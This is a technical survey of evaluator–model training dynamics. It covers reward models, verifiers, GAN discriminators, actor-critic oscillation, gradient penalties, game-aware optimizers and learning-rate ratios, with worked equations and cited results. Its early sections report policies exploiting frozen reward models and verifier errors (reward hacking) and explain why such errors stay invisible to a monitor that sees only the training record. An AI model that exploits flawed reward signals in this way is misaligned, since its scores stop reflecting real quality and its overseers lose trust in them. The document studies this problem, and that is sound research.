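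During training, an actor moves towards actions that the critic scores highly, and a score can be high because the action is good or because the critic is wrong. The actor therefore tends to arrive at overrated actions, and the critic's corrections tend to lower the scores of whatever the actor has just started doing. This phase can fairly be called adversarial, even though the critic's objective is not. It can end once the critic is accurate about the actions within the actor's reach, whereas a discriminator keeps opposing the generator until the generator matches the data.

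### What today's judges learn from outside the game

The evaluators now used to train language models range from those trained purely for accuracy to those trained purely for opposition. They also differ in what new information they receive while the policy trains.

| Judge | Outside information during policy training | Score of an overrated output |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model | None | Stays high |
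| Reward model retrained on new labels | Preferences between the policy's recent outputs | Falls towards its true value at the next retraining |
| Co-trained discriminator | Reference answers | Falls if the output is more common than in the references |
| Discriminator combined with a verifier | Reference answers and a check of correctness | Zero if the check fails, otherwise the discriminator's score |

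A frozen reward model finishes training before the policy starts, and this setup remains common. *EnGRICH* (2026) trains reward models with the help of human critiques, then keeps them frozen for 100 steps of GRPO. The policy's training uses only the questions from the original dataset, not the human preferences or critiques.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, proved that training against a fixed verifier cannot reveal the verifier's mistakes if it accepts every correct answer and possibly some wrong ones. Only the verifier's verdicts affect training, so a run produces the same record of prompts, answers and rewards whether the accepted answers are all correct or partly wrong. A monitor that sees only this record is therefore as likely to raise an alarm when all the accepted answers are correct as when some are wrong. No correction based on the record can guarantee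 fewer accepted errors without also risking the loss of correct answers. The argument extends to a frozen reward model, since its scores do not depend on the truth either. This is a worst-case result, and someone who knows the subject may still spot an obviously bad answer, but only by using information from outside the record. Moya and colleagues get such information from audits, which label some of the accepted answers as right or wrong.

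Retraining on new labels provides much more of such information. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated human labelers with a reward model of 7 billion parameters. In each of four rounds, they used this model to compare the latest policy's answers, trained a much smaller reward model on the comparisons and optimized a policy against the smaller model. In the first round, the policy's true score became negative once it moved far from its starting point. After four rounds, the score stayed positive at the same distance. The gap between the small model's scores and the true scores shrank each round, but gains slowed after the third, and the policy still exploited the small model to some extent. The best results came from keeping the labels from every round and restarting the policy from its original parameters, because policies that had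 exploited a reward model were hard to repair. The simulated labeler was perfectly consistent, so human labels might work less well.

A co-trained discriminator learns from reference examples, without outside judgments of the policy's answers, so the quality of those examples limits what the policy can learn from it. Damani and colleagues combined the two kinds of signal by multiplying the discriminator's probability by a verifier's score of 0 or 1, so an answer that resembles human work gets no reward unless it also passes the verifier. They needed the verifier for bug fixing because a policy trained on the discriminator's reward alone learned to make small, human-like edits but did not fix more bugs. The combined reward still includes the verifier's mistakes, except where the discriminator can detect that an answer exploiting them is unlike the references.

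### Is the most accurate judge the best one to train against?

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested whether the most accurate reward models also train the best policies, using a creative writing task and only Qwen3 models.

The reference judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, with readers' votes as labels. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. It then relabeled a separate set of story pairs, which was used to train smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. "Answer-Only" judges learned from examples to give an immediate verdict. "Thinking" judges wrote out their reasoning first and learned through GRPO, with a reward for correct verdicts.

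Raychev and colleagues then used each judge to train a policy. For every prompt, the policy wrote two stories, and the judge compared them in both orders to cancel any preference for the first or second position. Online DPO (direct preference optimization) then made the preferred story more likely relative to the other. The judges stayed fixed while the policies trained for about 460 steps. After training, they rated the policies by Elo, the chess rating system, with the reference judge deciding each contest.

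The Thinking judges were more accurate on the fixed test at every size, but the Answer-Only judges produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. The average gap between the peaks was 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. In five of the eight settings, the 95% interval for the gap lay entirely above zero. Policies trained by Thinking judges also fell further from their peaks by the end of training, by an average of 130 points compared with 60 for the others. In one run where the policy and its Thinking judge both had 4 billion parameters, that judge's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while the reference judge's rating fell from 803 to 501.

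The two kinds of judge differ in training method as well as format, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. A second experiment avoids this problem by using successive checkpoints of a single Thinking judge. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.7% to 82.3% over 300 training steps, but the checkpoint at step 250, which was 79.2% accurate, trained a better policy than the final one.

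One possible explanation is that some of a judge's errors matter more than others. If the judge picks the wrong story, the DPO update pushes the policy in the wrong direction, and the damage depends on how strongly that pair affects the policy. Two judges with the same error rate can therefore train the policy differently. The pairs that matter for training also come from the changing policy, while the test uses Reddit stories. Raychev and colleagues did not have the measurements to test this explanation.

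The ranking also depends heavily on the reference judge, an Answer-Only Qwen3 model that may share preferences with the Answer-Only judges. When a different and larger Qwen3 model compared the best policies from two settings, it preferred the Answer-Only side in 42 of 80 contests, which is too close to even to confirm the advantage. Policies could also earn high ratings despite repetition. In the setting where both models had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the top Answer-Only policy's stories began with the same line. The experiment is good evidence that a judge with higher test accuracy is not always more useful for training, but weak evidence that training with Answer-Only judges produces better writing.

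In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) found a similarly loose relationship with more conventional reward models. They trained four language models against 13 reward models each and compared the reward models' accuracy with the improvement in a simulated true reward. The correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even when the accuracy measure ignored errors they expected to be harmless. In their theory, an error can help by keeping the policy from stalling on a mediocre answer. Suppose the best answer is worth 1, a mediocre answer is worth 0.8 and everything else is worth −1. If the policy writes the mediocre answer far more often than the best one, accurate scores first concentrate it on the mediocre answer, where it can stall for a very long time. If the mediocre answer is wrongly scored at −1, the policy moves directly to the best one.

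A judge's accuracy can still predict how well it performs in other uses. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that a reward model's score on the benchmark strongly predicts how well it picks the best of several finished answers, a task that does not change the policy. In reinforcement learning, results also depended on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same model family.

Large differences in accuracy also matter in training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a judge that agreed with a reference panel 76–82% of the time with one that agreed 92%. The policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200, while the other was still improving at the final checkpoint, where it scored 0.316. In the creative-writing experiments, replacing a 4-billion-parameter Answer-Only judge with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the average of the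 five best ratings from 1,467 to 1,630 for a 4-billion-parameter policy. A fixed test is therefore useful for rejecting weak judges, but a three-point lead, like the one between the last two Thinking checkpoints, is a poor reason to choose one judge over another for training.

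## Why does training two networks at once go in circles?

Oscillation appears even in a game with no neural networks or noisy data. One player chooses a number $x$ to make the product $xy$ small, and the other chooses $y$ to make it large. The solution is the Nash equilibrium $x=y=0$, where neither player can do better by changing only its own number.

In simultaneous gradient play with step size $\eta$, each player follows the gradient of its own objective and treats the other's number as fixed:

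$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta x_t$$

If play starts at $x=1$, $y=0$, the positive $x$ makes $y$ rise, and the positive $y$ then makes $x$ fall. When $x$ reaches zero, $y$ is near its largest value, so $x$ keeps falling and becomes negative. The negative $x$ then makes $y$ fall, and the pair keeps circling the solution.

The combined step is always at a right angle to the line between the current point and the solution. It is therefore a step along the tangent of a circle, which ends slightly outside the circle. Pythagoras' theorem gives the exact growth:

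$$x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2=(1+\eta^2)(x_t^2+y_t^2)$$

At $\eta=0.1$, each step multiplies the distance from the solution by about 1.005, and 100 steps multiply it by about 1.64. Smaller steps slow this drift, but no step size brings the players closer to the solution. One lap takes about 63 steps at $\eta=0.1$ and increases the distance by 37%, while at $\eta=0.01$ it takes about 628 steps and increases the distance by 3%.

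*A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) uses this game as a miniature GAN. It has the same form as a Wasserstein GAN with two linear networks. (In a Wasserstein GAN, the discriminator outputs a score with a limited slope instead of a probability.) The paper proves that alternating updates, in which $y$ responds to the new value of $x$, stay within a bounded distance of the solution but never reach it. The average of all the points on the alternating path converges to the solution, whereas the average of the simultaneous path diverges.

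The extragradient method fixes the problem by looking one step ahead. Each player takes a trial step, computes the gradient at the trial point, and then applies that gradient from the original point. In this game the update becomes

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta y_t-\eta^2x_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta x_t-\eta^2y_t$$

The last term in each update pulls towards zero. Each step now multiplies the squared distance by $1-\eta^2+\eta^4$, which is 0.9901 at $\eta=0.1$. After 100 steps, the distance is about 0.61 of its starting value.

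### The Dirac-GAN and the gradient penalty

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) analyzes an equally small GAN called the Dirac-GAN, after the Dirac distribution, which is concentrated at a single point. All the real data lie at 0, and the generator puts all its samples at one point $\theta$. The discriminator's raw score for a sample $x$ is $\psi x$, a straight line with slope $\psi$.

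If $\theta$ is positive, the discriminator learns a negative slope, which moves the generator down towards the data. The slope is steepest when the generator reaches 0. The generator now matches the data perfectly, but the discriminator still pushes it past 0, and the same process repeats on the other side.

Close to the solution and with very small steps, training with the original GAN loss follows

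$$\theta'=\tfrac12\psi,\qquad \psi'=-\tfrac12\theta$$

where a prime means the rate of change. The eigenvalues of this system's matrix of coefficients describe the motion. Their real part gives the rate at which the distance from the solution grows, or shrinks if it is negative, and their imaginary part gives the speed of rotation. Here the eigenvalues are $\pm i/2$, so the motion is pure rotation. Mescheder and colleagues also proved that $\theta^2+\psi^2$ stays constant along the entire path, even far from the solution. With steps of any finite size, simultaneous updates move outwards, and alternating updates cycled in their simulations.

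A zero-centered gradient penalty adds the squared slope of the discriminator's score to its loss:

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2\right]$$

In this formula $D$ is the raw score, and the average runs over either real or generated samples. In the Dirac-GAN the penalty is simply $\gamma\psi^2/2$. It adds $-\gamma\psi$ to the equation for $\psi'$ and changes the eigenvalues to

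$$\lambda=-\frac{\gamma}{2}\pm\sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4}-\frac14}$$

Both eigenvalues have negative real parts for every positive $\gamma$, so training that starts near the solution converges to it if the steps are small enough. At $\gamma=0.6$ the eigenvalues are $-0.3\pm0.4i$, and the path spirals inwards. At $\gamma=1$ the rotation disappears. A much stronger penalty slows training down again. At $\gamma=2.6$ the eigenvalues are $-2.5$ and $-0.1$, and the $-0.1$ makes the final approach a third as fast as at $\gamma=0.6$.

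Whether training converges can depend on the slope that the penalty favors. WGAN-GP, a popular version of the Wasserstein GAN, pushes the size of the discriminator's slope towards 1 instead of 0. The discriminator therefore keeps a slope even when the generator is already correct, and Mescheder and colleagues found that WGAN-GP does not converge on the Dirac-GAN. They acknowledge that it has worked well on real images, so failure on this example does not rule out a good generator.

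Real images probably cause the same problem as the Dirac-GAN's single data point. An earlier proof showed that GANs converge locally without any penalty when the real and generated distributions are spread smoothly over the whole space, but natural images probably occupy only a thin surface in the space of all possible pixel values. The ordinary loss does nothing to remove a discriminator slope that points away from that surface.

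Mescheder and colleagues proved that GANs with a zero-centered penalty converge in this case too. Their proof assumes that the generator can match the data exactly, that the discriminator can detect any deviation, and that training starts close to the solution. In experiments on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and on faces at a resolution of 1024 × 1024, training quickly led to mode collapse without a penalty but remained stable with a penalty on the real images.

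### Why a critic's loss damps the oscillation

The same analysis explains why the one-step example from Zheng and colleagues cycled before settling. The critic there estimates the reward $-\theta^2/5$ as $w\theta$, so its squared error is $(w\theta+\theta^2/5)^2$. With very small steps at equal learning rates, the two parameters follow

$$\theta'=w,\qquad w'=-2\theta\left(w\theta+\tfrac15\theta^2\right)$$

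Since $w$ equals $\theta'$, substituting it into the second equation gives

$$\theta''+2\theta^2\theta'+\tfrac25\theta^3=0$$

This equation describes an oscillator, like a weight on a spring. The last term is the spring's pull towards zero, and the middle term is friction. The two GAN-like games reduce to equations of the same kind:

| Game | Equation | Friction |
|---|---|---|
| $xy$ game | $x''+x=0$ | None |
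| Dirac-GAN with penalty, near the solution | $\theta''+\gamma\theta'+\tfrac14\theta=0$ | $\gamma$, from the gradient penalty |
| One-step actor and critic | $\theta''+2\theta^2\theta'+\tfrac25\theta^3=0$ | $2\theta^2$, from the squared error |

In each case the friction equals the curvature of the evaluator's loss with respect to its own parameter. The penalty $\gamma\psi^2/2$ has curvature $\gamma$, and the critic's squared error has curvature $2\theta^2$. In the $xy$ game, the objective for $y$ is linear, so it has no curvature and provides no friction. A critic's regression loss provides some of the friction that GAN researchers had to add with a penalty.

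The oscillator's energy, $\theta'^2/2+\theta^4/10$, falls at the rate $2\theta^2\theta'^2$, so the oscillation eventually dies out. But the damping almost disappears near the solution, because at $\theta=0$ the critic's estimate is zero for every $w$ and the error can't correct $w$. Over one full cycle, an oscillation with amplitude 0.1 shrinks by roughly a fifth, and one with amplitude 0.01 by only about 2%. Both eigenvalues at the solution are zero, so the test that worked for the Dirac-GAN can't be used to show that training converges.

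Adding curvature to the actor's objective also helps. Zheng and colleagues added an entropy bonus, as in the soft actor-critic (SAC) algorithm, and training with ordinary gradients then converged much faster. They suggest that this partly explains why SAC outperforms DDPG on simulated locomotion tasks. The usual explanation is that the bonus encourages exploration, and their experiments do not separate the two effects. An actor can also avoid the cycling by anticipating how the critic will respond.

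Freezing the critic would stop the rotation, because rotation needs two learners. For the same reason, a language model that trains against a frozen judge cannot cycle in this way. But if the critic were frozen at $w=0.5$, the actor would move to $\theta=1$, one of the two worst actions available.

### What game-aware optimizers change

Gradient descent on a single objective does not rotate around a minimum, because the matrix of second derivatives is symmetric and so has real eigenvalues. In a game, each player's gradient comes from a different objective, so the combined matrix of second derivatives, $H$, need not be symmetric. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018) splits $H$ into a symmetric part $S$ and an antisymmetric part $A$, whose entries change sign when its rows and columns are swapped.

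If $A$ is zero everywhere, the players are in effect descending a single shared function. If $S$ is zero everywhere and the players update continuously, the squared size of the combined gradient stays constant, which makes the players cycle in the $xy$ game. A zero-sum game doesn't have to rotate. For example, when the losses are $x^2+y^2$ and $-(x^2+y^2)$, neither player's gradient depends on the other's number.

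Most games have both parts, and strong rotation then forces the players to take small steps. Balduzzi and colleagues tested the losses $\tfrac12x^2+10xy$ and $\tfrac12y^2-10xy$. Gradient descent would converge at any step size below 2 without the $xy$ terms, but they lower the limit to about 0.02. In their experiments, gradient descent converged extremely slowly at 0.01 and diverged at 0.032.

Game-aware optimizers change the update to counter this rotation. If $\omega$ denotes the parameters of both players and $\xi$ their combined gradient, the ordinary update is $\omega_{t+1}=\omega_t-\eta\xi_t$.

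**Consensus optimization** replaces $\xi$ with $\xi+\lambda H^\top\xi$. Since $H^\top\xi$ is the gradient of $\tfrac12\|\xi\|^2$, subtracting it moves the players towards points where both gradients vanish. In the $xy$ game, it moves them straight towards zero. *The Numerics of GANs* (2017) reports that the method kept the losses almost constant in an experiment where alternating updates made them fluctuate heavily. But gradients also vanish at maxima. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example in which both players minimize $-\tfrac{\kappa}{2}(x^2+y^2)$, and consensus optimization takes them to the origin, where their loss is highest, when $\lambda$ is larger than $1/\kappa$.

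**Symplectic gradient adjustment** uses $\xi+\lambda A^\top\xi$, which corrects only the rotational part. It changes nothing when the players share a single objective, so it avoids that failure. A positive $\lambda$ can still attract the players to an unstable point when rotation is strong, so Balduzzi and colleagues added a test that chooses the sign of $\lambda$ at each step. They trained a small GAN on 16 clusters in a grid. Simultaneous gradient descent collapsed onto some clusters and later hopped between them, while the adjusted version learned all 16.

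**Extragradient** makes a similar correction without computing second derivatives. The gradient at the trial point is approximately $\xi-\eta H\xi$. If the game is purely rotational, $-H$ equals $H^\top$, so this expression matches the previous two methods with $\lambda=\eta$. Extragradient computes two gradients per update.

**Optimism** avoids the second computation by reusing the previous gradient:

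$$\omega_{t+1}=\omega_t-\eta\xi_t-\eta(\xi_t-\xi_{t-1})$$

The last term assumes that the gradient will keep changing as it did on the previous step. In *Training GANs with Optimism*, Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues (2017) proved that with this update the players' final parameters converge in bilinear games, which generalize the $xy$ game to many dimensions. When the parameters have no constraints, this method is the same as the one-gradient version of extragradient that Gidel, Berard and colleagues call extrapolation from the past.

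**Negative momentum** subtracts a fraction of the previous move, whereas ordinary momentum adds one. Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues (2018), in *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics*, liken it to friction. They proved that it converges in bilinear games with alternating updates but not with simultaneous ones. Zero or positive momentum converges with neither. They also found that the momentum values used in GAN papers had been falling over time.

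**Lookahead averaging** saves a copy of the parameters, trains for several steps, then moves the parameters part of the way back to the copy. If the path curves around the solution, a point on the straight line between its start and end lies inside the curve, closer to the solution. *Taming GANs with Lookahead-Minmax* (2020) contrasts this with the moving averages that many GANs use for their final output. Those averages can improve the samples, but they don't affect training, so they can't stop it from diverging.

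The table applies each method to the $xy$ game for 100 steps at $\eta=0.1$.

| Method | Extra cost | Final distance, from a start of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous gradients | None | 1.64 |
| Alternating gradients | None | Between 0.95 and 1.05 |
| Extragradient | A second gradient per step | 0.61 |
| Optimism | One stored gradient | About 0.61 |
| Consensus or symplectic adjustment, $\lambda=0.1$ | Products with second derivatives | 0.61 |
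| The same, $\lambda=1$ | The same | Below 0.0001 |
| Alternating gradients, momentum −0.5 | One stored move | About 0.86 |
| Lookahead, halfway back every 10 steps | One stored copy | 0.35 |

These results are not a ranking of the methods, because they depend heavily on the settings. In extragradient and optimism, the strength of the pull towards the solution depends on the step size, whereas the user can strengthen it separately through $\lambda$. A strong pull is harmless here because this game has only one stationary point.

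The gains on real images were smaller. Gidel, Berard and colleagues compared variants of Adam, a standard optimizer for deep networks, on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. They used the inception score, which is higher when images are both recognizable and varied. With a WGAN-GP, simultaneous Adam scored 7.51, alternating Adam 7.57 and the extragradient version 7.90. Averaging the parameters over training helped more than changing the optimizer, raising the alternating version to 8.01 and the extragradient version to 8.47.

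With an ordinary Wasserstein GAN, the extragradient version scored 6.38, against 6.05 for simultaneous Adam with no correction. Extrapolation from the past and optimistic Adam take less computation than extragradient and should work about as well in theory, but they scored 5.98 and 5.74, less than uncorrected Adam. However, Daskalakis and colleagues found that optimistic Adam beat ordinary Adam on CIFAR-10, so its benefit seems to depend on the setup.

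### Do real GANs rotate?

Results from two-parameter games might not hold for networks with millions of parameters. In *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019) looked for rotation in GANs trained on a mixture of two bell curves, on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. They used both the non-saturating loss and WGAN-GP.

They first drew a straight line from the initial parameters to the best ones found in training, then recorded the angle between this line and the combined gradient. If the parameters were heading straight for the solution, the gradient would line up with the line and abruptly reverse just past its end. Rotation instead produces a distinctive bump near the end. They found the bump in every GAN they tested, usually together with some reversal, so the parameters were both rotating around the solution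 and moving towards it. An ordinary single-objective problem showed no bump.

The second measurement was of the largest eigenvalues at the end of training, many of which had large imaginary parts. With the non-saturating loss, the eigenvalues lay close to the imaginary axis, as in the undamped Dirac-GAN. Those for WGAN-GP were further to the stable side. This is good evidence that rotation occurs in realistic image GANs, but weaker evidence that it causes their instability, since the measurements came from the best-performing parameters and not from failed runs.

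Berard and colleagues also found that training had not reached a Nash equilibrium, even though the images were good. The generator was usually at a saddle point of its own loss, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. With the discriminator held fixed, the generator could therefore still have lowered its loss.

A small example in the same work shows how such a point can still be stable. As the generator starts to move downhill, the discriminator's updates turn the saddle, so the downhill direction becomes uphill. A ball can stay at the center of a rotating saddle for the same reason. GANs perform well at these points, which suggests that a Nash equilibrium may be the wrong target for training them.

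### Missing equilibria and persistent cycles

A game may have no equilibrium. Suppose one player chooses $x$ to minimize $(x-y)^2$ and the other chooses $y$ to maximize it, with both numbers between −1 and 1. The best $x$ is always equal to $y$, but the best $y$ is always at the end of the range farther from $x$. These conditions cannot both hold, so at least one player can always do better by changing their number. Both gradients are zero whenever $x=y$, so an optimizer that searches for zero gradients can stop there, even though this is the worst possible outcome for the player choosing $y$.

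Neural networks do not satisfy the convexity conditions that would guarantee an equilibrium in which each network has one fixed setting of its parameters. Gidel, Berard and colleagues note that standard GAN games may have no equilibrium and that little was known about when they do. Their convergence proofs assume a well-behaved game in which an equilibrium exists. Even when an equilibrium is certain to exist, finding one can be impractical. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that the general problem is PPAD-hard, which means no fast algorithm for it is known.

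Even when an equilibrium exists, common algorithms can cycle around it forever. Daskalakis and colleagues cite a proof that a broad family of methods, including versions of gradient descent, does this in zero-sum games like the $xy$ game. Averaging the parameters over time gives an approximate equilibrium in convex games, but this guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks.

"Training GANs with Optimism" tested several common remedies on a Wasserstein GAN that only had to learn the average of its data. Momentum, extra discriminator steps and a WGAN-GP penalty made the cycles narrower but did not remove them, while optimistic updates converged. The penalty's failure is consistent with the Dirac-GAN analysis, since the WGAN-GP penalty is not centered at zero.

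### Why gradient penalties became more common than new optimizers

Game-aware optimizers all add computation or tuning. Extragradient doubles the number of gradient computations, and symplectic adjustment adds two products with second derivatives, which take about as much computation as two more passes of backpropagation. Lookahead has two extra settings to tune. A gradient penalty also takes extra computation, but it changes only the discriminator's loss and works with an ordinary optimizer. It also reduces the rotation by adding the curvature whose absence causes it.

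StyleGAN, an influential family of image generators, combines a gradient penalty with the non-saturating loss. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) introduces R3GAN, made by removing StyleGAN2's many special tricks and modernizing its networks. R3GAN also uses gradient penalties, which are zero-centered, with a loss that compares generated images with real ones. Huang and colleagues knew of the benefits of negative momentum but set momentum to zero, because the best negative value is difficult to tune and would add another setting. FID measures the difference between real and generated images, and lower is better. On a set of face photographs, R3GAN had an FID of 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2.

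Five years earlier, a GAN trained with Lookahead-minmax had reached an FID of 12.19 on CIFAR-10, better than a model 30 times its size. Game-aware optimizers can therefore work on images, but Huang and colleagues showed that a GAN can perform well without one.

Their experiments also showed a limit of the theory behind the penalties. On a test set with 1,000 combinations of digits, training diverged early when they penalized the discriminator's slope only on real images, and changing the penalty's strength from 0.1 to 100 did not help. Penalizing the slope on both real and generated images made training stable. The convergence proof for the single penalty assumes that training starts near the solution, where generated images already resemble real ones. Early in training they look very different, so a penalty on real images does little to limit the slope on generated ones, and in the failed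 runs that slope exploded.

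## How fast should the evaluator learn, and how stale may it be?

Convergence proofs for actor-critic methods and GANs usually assume that the evaluator learns much faster than the model it scores, but practitioners often slow the evaluator down. DDPG and its successors keep an older copy of the critic and update it gradually, and other methods average a network's parameters over time. This mostly doesn't conflict with the proofs' assumption, because of which copy trains the policy. The DDPG actor learns to raise the newest critic's score, as the losses written out by Zheng and colleagues show. The older copy only supplies the critic's training targets, which is less dangerous than using its score to train the policy.

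### Why a fast evaluator helps

In the one-step example where the reward is $-\theta^2/5$ and the critic estimates it as $w\theta$, equal learning rates made the two parameters cycle. If the critic learns almost instantly, it stays at $w=-\theta/5$, where its estimate of the current reward is exact. The actor follows $\theta'=-\theta/5$ and moves directly toward the best action, 0. The critic's slope has the right sign, though it is only half that of the true reward.

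Konda and Tsitsiklis proved a general result of this kind in *On Actor-Critic Algorithms*. Both step sizes shrink during training, and the ratio of the actor's to the critic's goes to zero. For example, the actor's step could be $1/k$ at update $k$ and the critic's $1/k^{0.6}$, which makes the critic's step about 250 times as large after a million updates. The policy then changes slowly enough for the critic to keep up with it.

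Their critic is a weighted sum of features, which must include the features that the actor's gradient depends on. For a critic that does not bootstrap, they proved that the gradient of the policy's average cost comes arbitrarily close to zero again and again. If the critic bootstraps only a little, the gradient gets almost as close. This guarantee is weaker than convergence to a good policy, since the gradient also vanishes at poor local optima. The guarantee also does not cover neural-network critics. Theorists still use the same ordering. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), which analyzes several agents learning together, derives its equations by letting the environment settle first, then the critic, and finally the actor.

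Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, 2017) applied the argument to GANs by giving each network its own learning rate. They reasoned that the discriminator must learn a new pattern before the generator can learn it from the discriminator, and that a generator that changes too fast keeps driving the discriminator into new regions before it has learned the old ones. They proved that training converges to a local Nash equilibrium when the generator's learning rate shrinks faster than the discriminator's. With equal timescales, the available theory guarantees only that training keeps returning to some neighborhood of the solution, and that neighborhood can be very large.

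Heusel and colleagues assume that the discriminator would settle at an optimum if the generator stopped moving. The Dirac-GAN violates this assumption. When the generator's point is away from the data, an unpenalized discriminator can always reduce its loss by making its slope steeper, so it never settles. They suggest adding weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, to satisfy the assumption. In the Dirac-GAN, weight decay and the gradient penalty are the same because the slope is the discriminator's only parameter.

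### Is a finite speed ratio enough?

These proofs let the speed ratio grow without limit. Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, note that training with such schedules often stalls because the faster network converges too quickly. In a GAN, the discriminator may then give the generator too little information to improve. Fiez and Ratliff instead studied a fixed ratio $\tau$, where the evaluator's learning rate is $\tau$ times the policy's.

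The right target for a fast evaluator is not always a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the policy chooses $x$ to lower

$$f(x,y)=-x^2+5xy-y^2$$

and the evaluator chooses $y$ to raise it. With $y$ fixed at 0, the policy's choice of $x=0$ is the worst one available, because $-x^2$ is highest there. But the evaluator's best response to any $x$ is $y=5x/2$, which turns $f$ into $5.25x^2$, and $x=0$ is then the best choice. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, use this function as an example of a local minimax point. At such a point the evaluator cannot improve by a small change, and neither can the policy once the evaluator has responded.

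Simultaneous gradient play converges to this point only if $\tau > 1$. At $\tau = 1$ the players circle it, and below 1 they move away. Berard and colleagues found that trained generators were usually at saddle points of their own loss. Such a point can still be a proper solution when the evaluator responds quickly.

Jin and colleagues proved that as $\tau$ goes to infinity, the points where training can settle are exactly the local minimax points, apart from degenerate cases, but that no single finite ratio achieves this in every game. Fiez and Ratliff showed that each non-degenerate local minimax point becomes stable above some finite threshold, which they show how to compute, and that a point that is not a solution eventually becomes unstable as $\tau$ increases. In one of their simulated games, training settled at a meaningless point with $\tau=0.75$ but reached a Nash equilibrium with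 $\tau=5$ or 12. The threshold depends on the game, so a ratio that works for one model may fail for another.

### How much faster is best?

The linearized Dirac-GAN is simple enough to calculate the effect of every ratio. With a gradient penalty of strength $\gamma$, training near the solution follows

$$\theta'=\tfrac12\psi,\qquad \psi'=-\tau\left(\tfrac12\theta+\gamma\psi\right)$$

and the eigenvalues are

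$$\lambda=-\frac{\tau\gamma}{2}\pm\frac12\sqrt{\tau^2\gamma^2-\tau}$$

Without a penalty they are $\pm i\sqrt\tau/2$. A faster discriminator then makes the two networks circle faster but never brings them closer to the solution. With any positive penalty, training converges at every ratio, and the rotation ends once $\tau$ reaches $1/\gamma^2$. At $\gamma=0.5$ this happens at $\tau=4$:

| Evaluator speed $\tau$ | Eigenvalues | Rate of approach |
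|---|---|---|
| 1 | $-0.25\pm0.43i$ | 0.25 |
| 2 | $-0.5\pm0.5i$ | 0.5 |
| 4 | $-1$ (twice) | 1 |
| 16 | $-0.54$ and $-7.46$ | 0.54 |
| Very large | One near $-0.5$, the other far below | 0.5 |

Convergence is fastest at the ratio where the rotation ends. Above that ratio, the discriminator is always near its best response, and the generator's own speed limits convergence. The convergence rate stays at least half its maximum however fast the discriminator becomes, for any value of $\gamma$. But the large negative eigenvalue limits the step size, so convergence at a very high ratio is slower in practice than the rates in the table.

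Some rotation can therefore be harmless. Fiez and Ratliff simulated the Dirac-GAN with a penalty of 0.3 and found that training converged faster at $\tau=8$, where it still rotated, than at $\tau=16$, where it did not. The formula gives convergence rates of 1.2 at $\tau=8$ and 1.07 at $\tau=16$.

They also trained image GANs with a gradient penalty and the non-saturating loss, keeping the generator's learning rate fixed and raising the discriminator's. The table gives FID on CIFAR-10 (lower is better) after 300,000 updates, averaged over three runs. Each score comes from a running average of the generator's parameters, and the columns show results for the shortest and longest averages they tried.

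| Evaluator speed $\tau$ | Shortest average | Longest average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.1 | 22.4 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 18.5 |
| 4 | 20.7 | 17.7 |
| 8 | 21.1 | 18.5 |

Doubling the discriminator's speed helped more than the longer average did. The longer average helped most at $\tau=1$, perhaps because both remedies reduce the same oscillation. On face photographs, a ratio of 8 lost most of its advantage over equal speeds when the penalty was ten times as strong. This fits the Dirac-GAN prediction that a stronger penalty lowers the best ratio. But the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the ratio from that of the discriminator's learning rate, which may have been too low at $\tau=1$.

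Heusel and colleagues warn that learning rates do not directly determine how fast the networks learn relative to each other. A step of a given size in one network may disturb the other only slightly, so the discriminator can sometimes keep up even when the generator has the larger learning rate. The ratio of learning rates therefore needs tuning for each pair of networks.

### Extra evaluator steps and delayed actors

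Training the discriminator for several steps per generator step, as Wasserstein GANs usually do, has nearly the same local effect as raising $\tau$. It takes more computation than changing a learning rate, because each extra step requires another gradient. Freezing whichever network is too strong is an adaptive version of the same idea. In the actor-critic variant that Pfau and Vinyals describe, the size of the critic's error determines which network stops learning.

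TD3 delays the actor for a similar reason. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) introduced it in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* as a more stable version of DDPG. They argued that a poor value estimate produces a poor policy, which makes the estimate worse, so the critic should reduce its error before the actor is updated again. TD3 updates the actor once for every two critic updates. They expected a longer delay to reduce the critic's errors further, but they trained the critic only once per time step and did not want to leave the actor with too few updates.

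Removing the delay from the full algorithm had mixed effects on the average return:

| Simulated robot | With delay | Without delay |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,305 | 2,407 |
| Ant | 4,185 | 3,754 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,533 | 9,591 |
| Walker2d | 4,565 | 4,696 |

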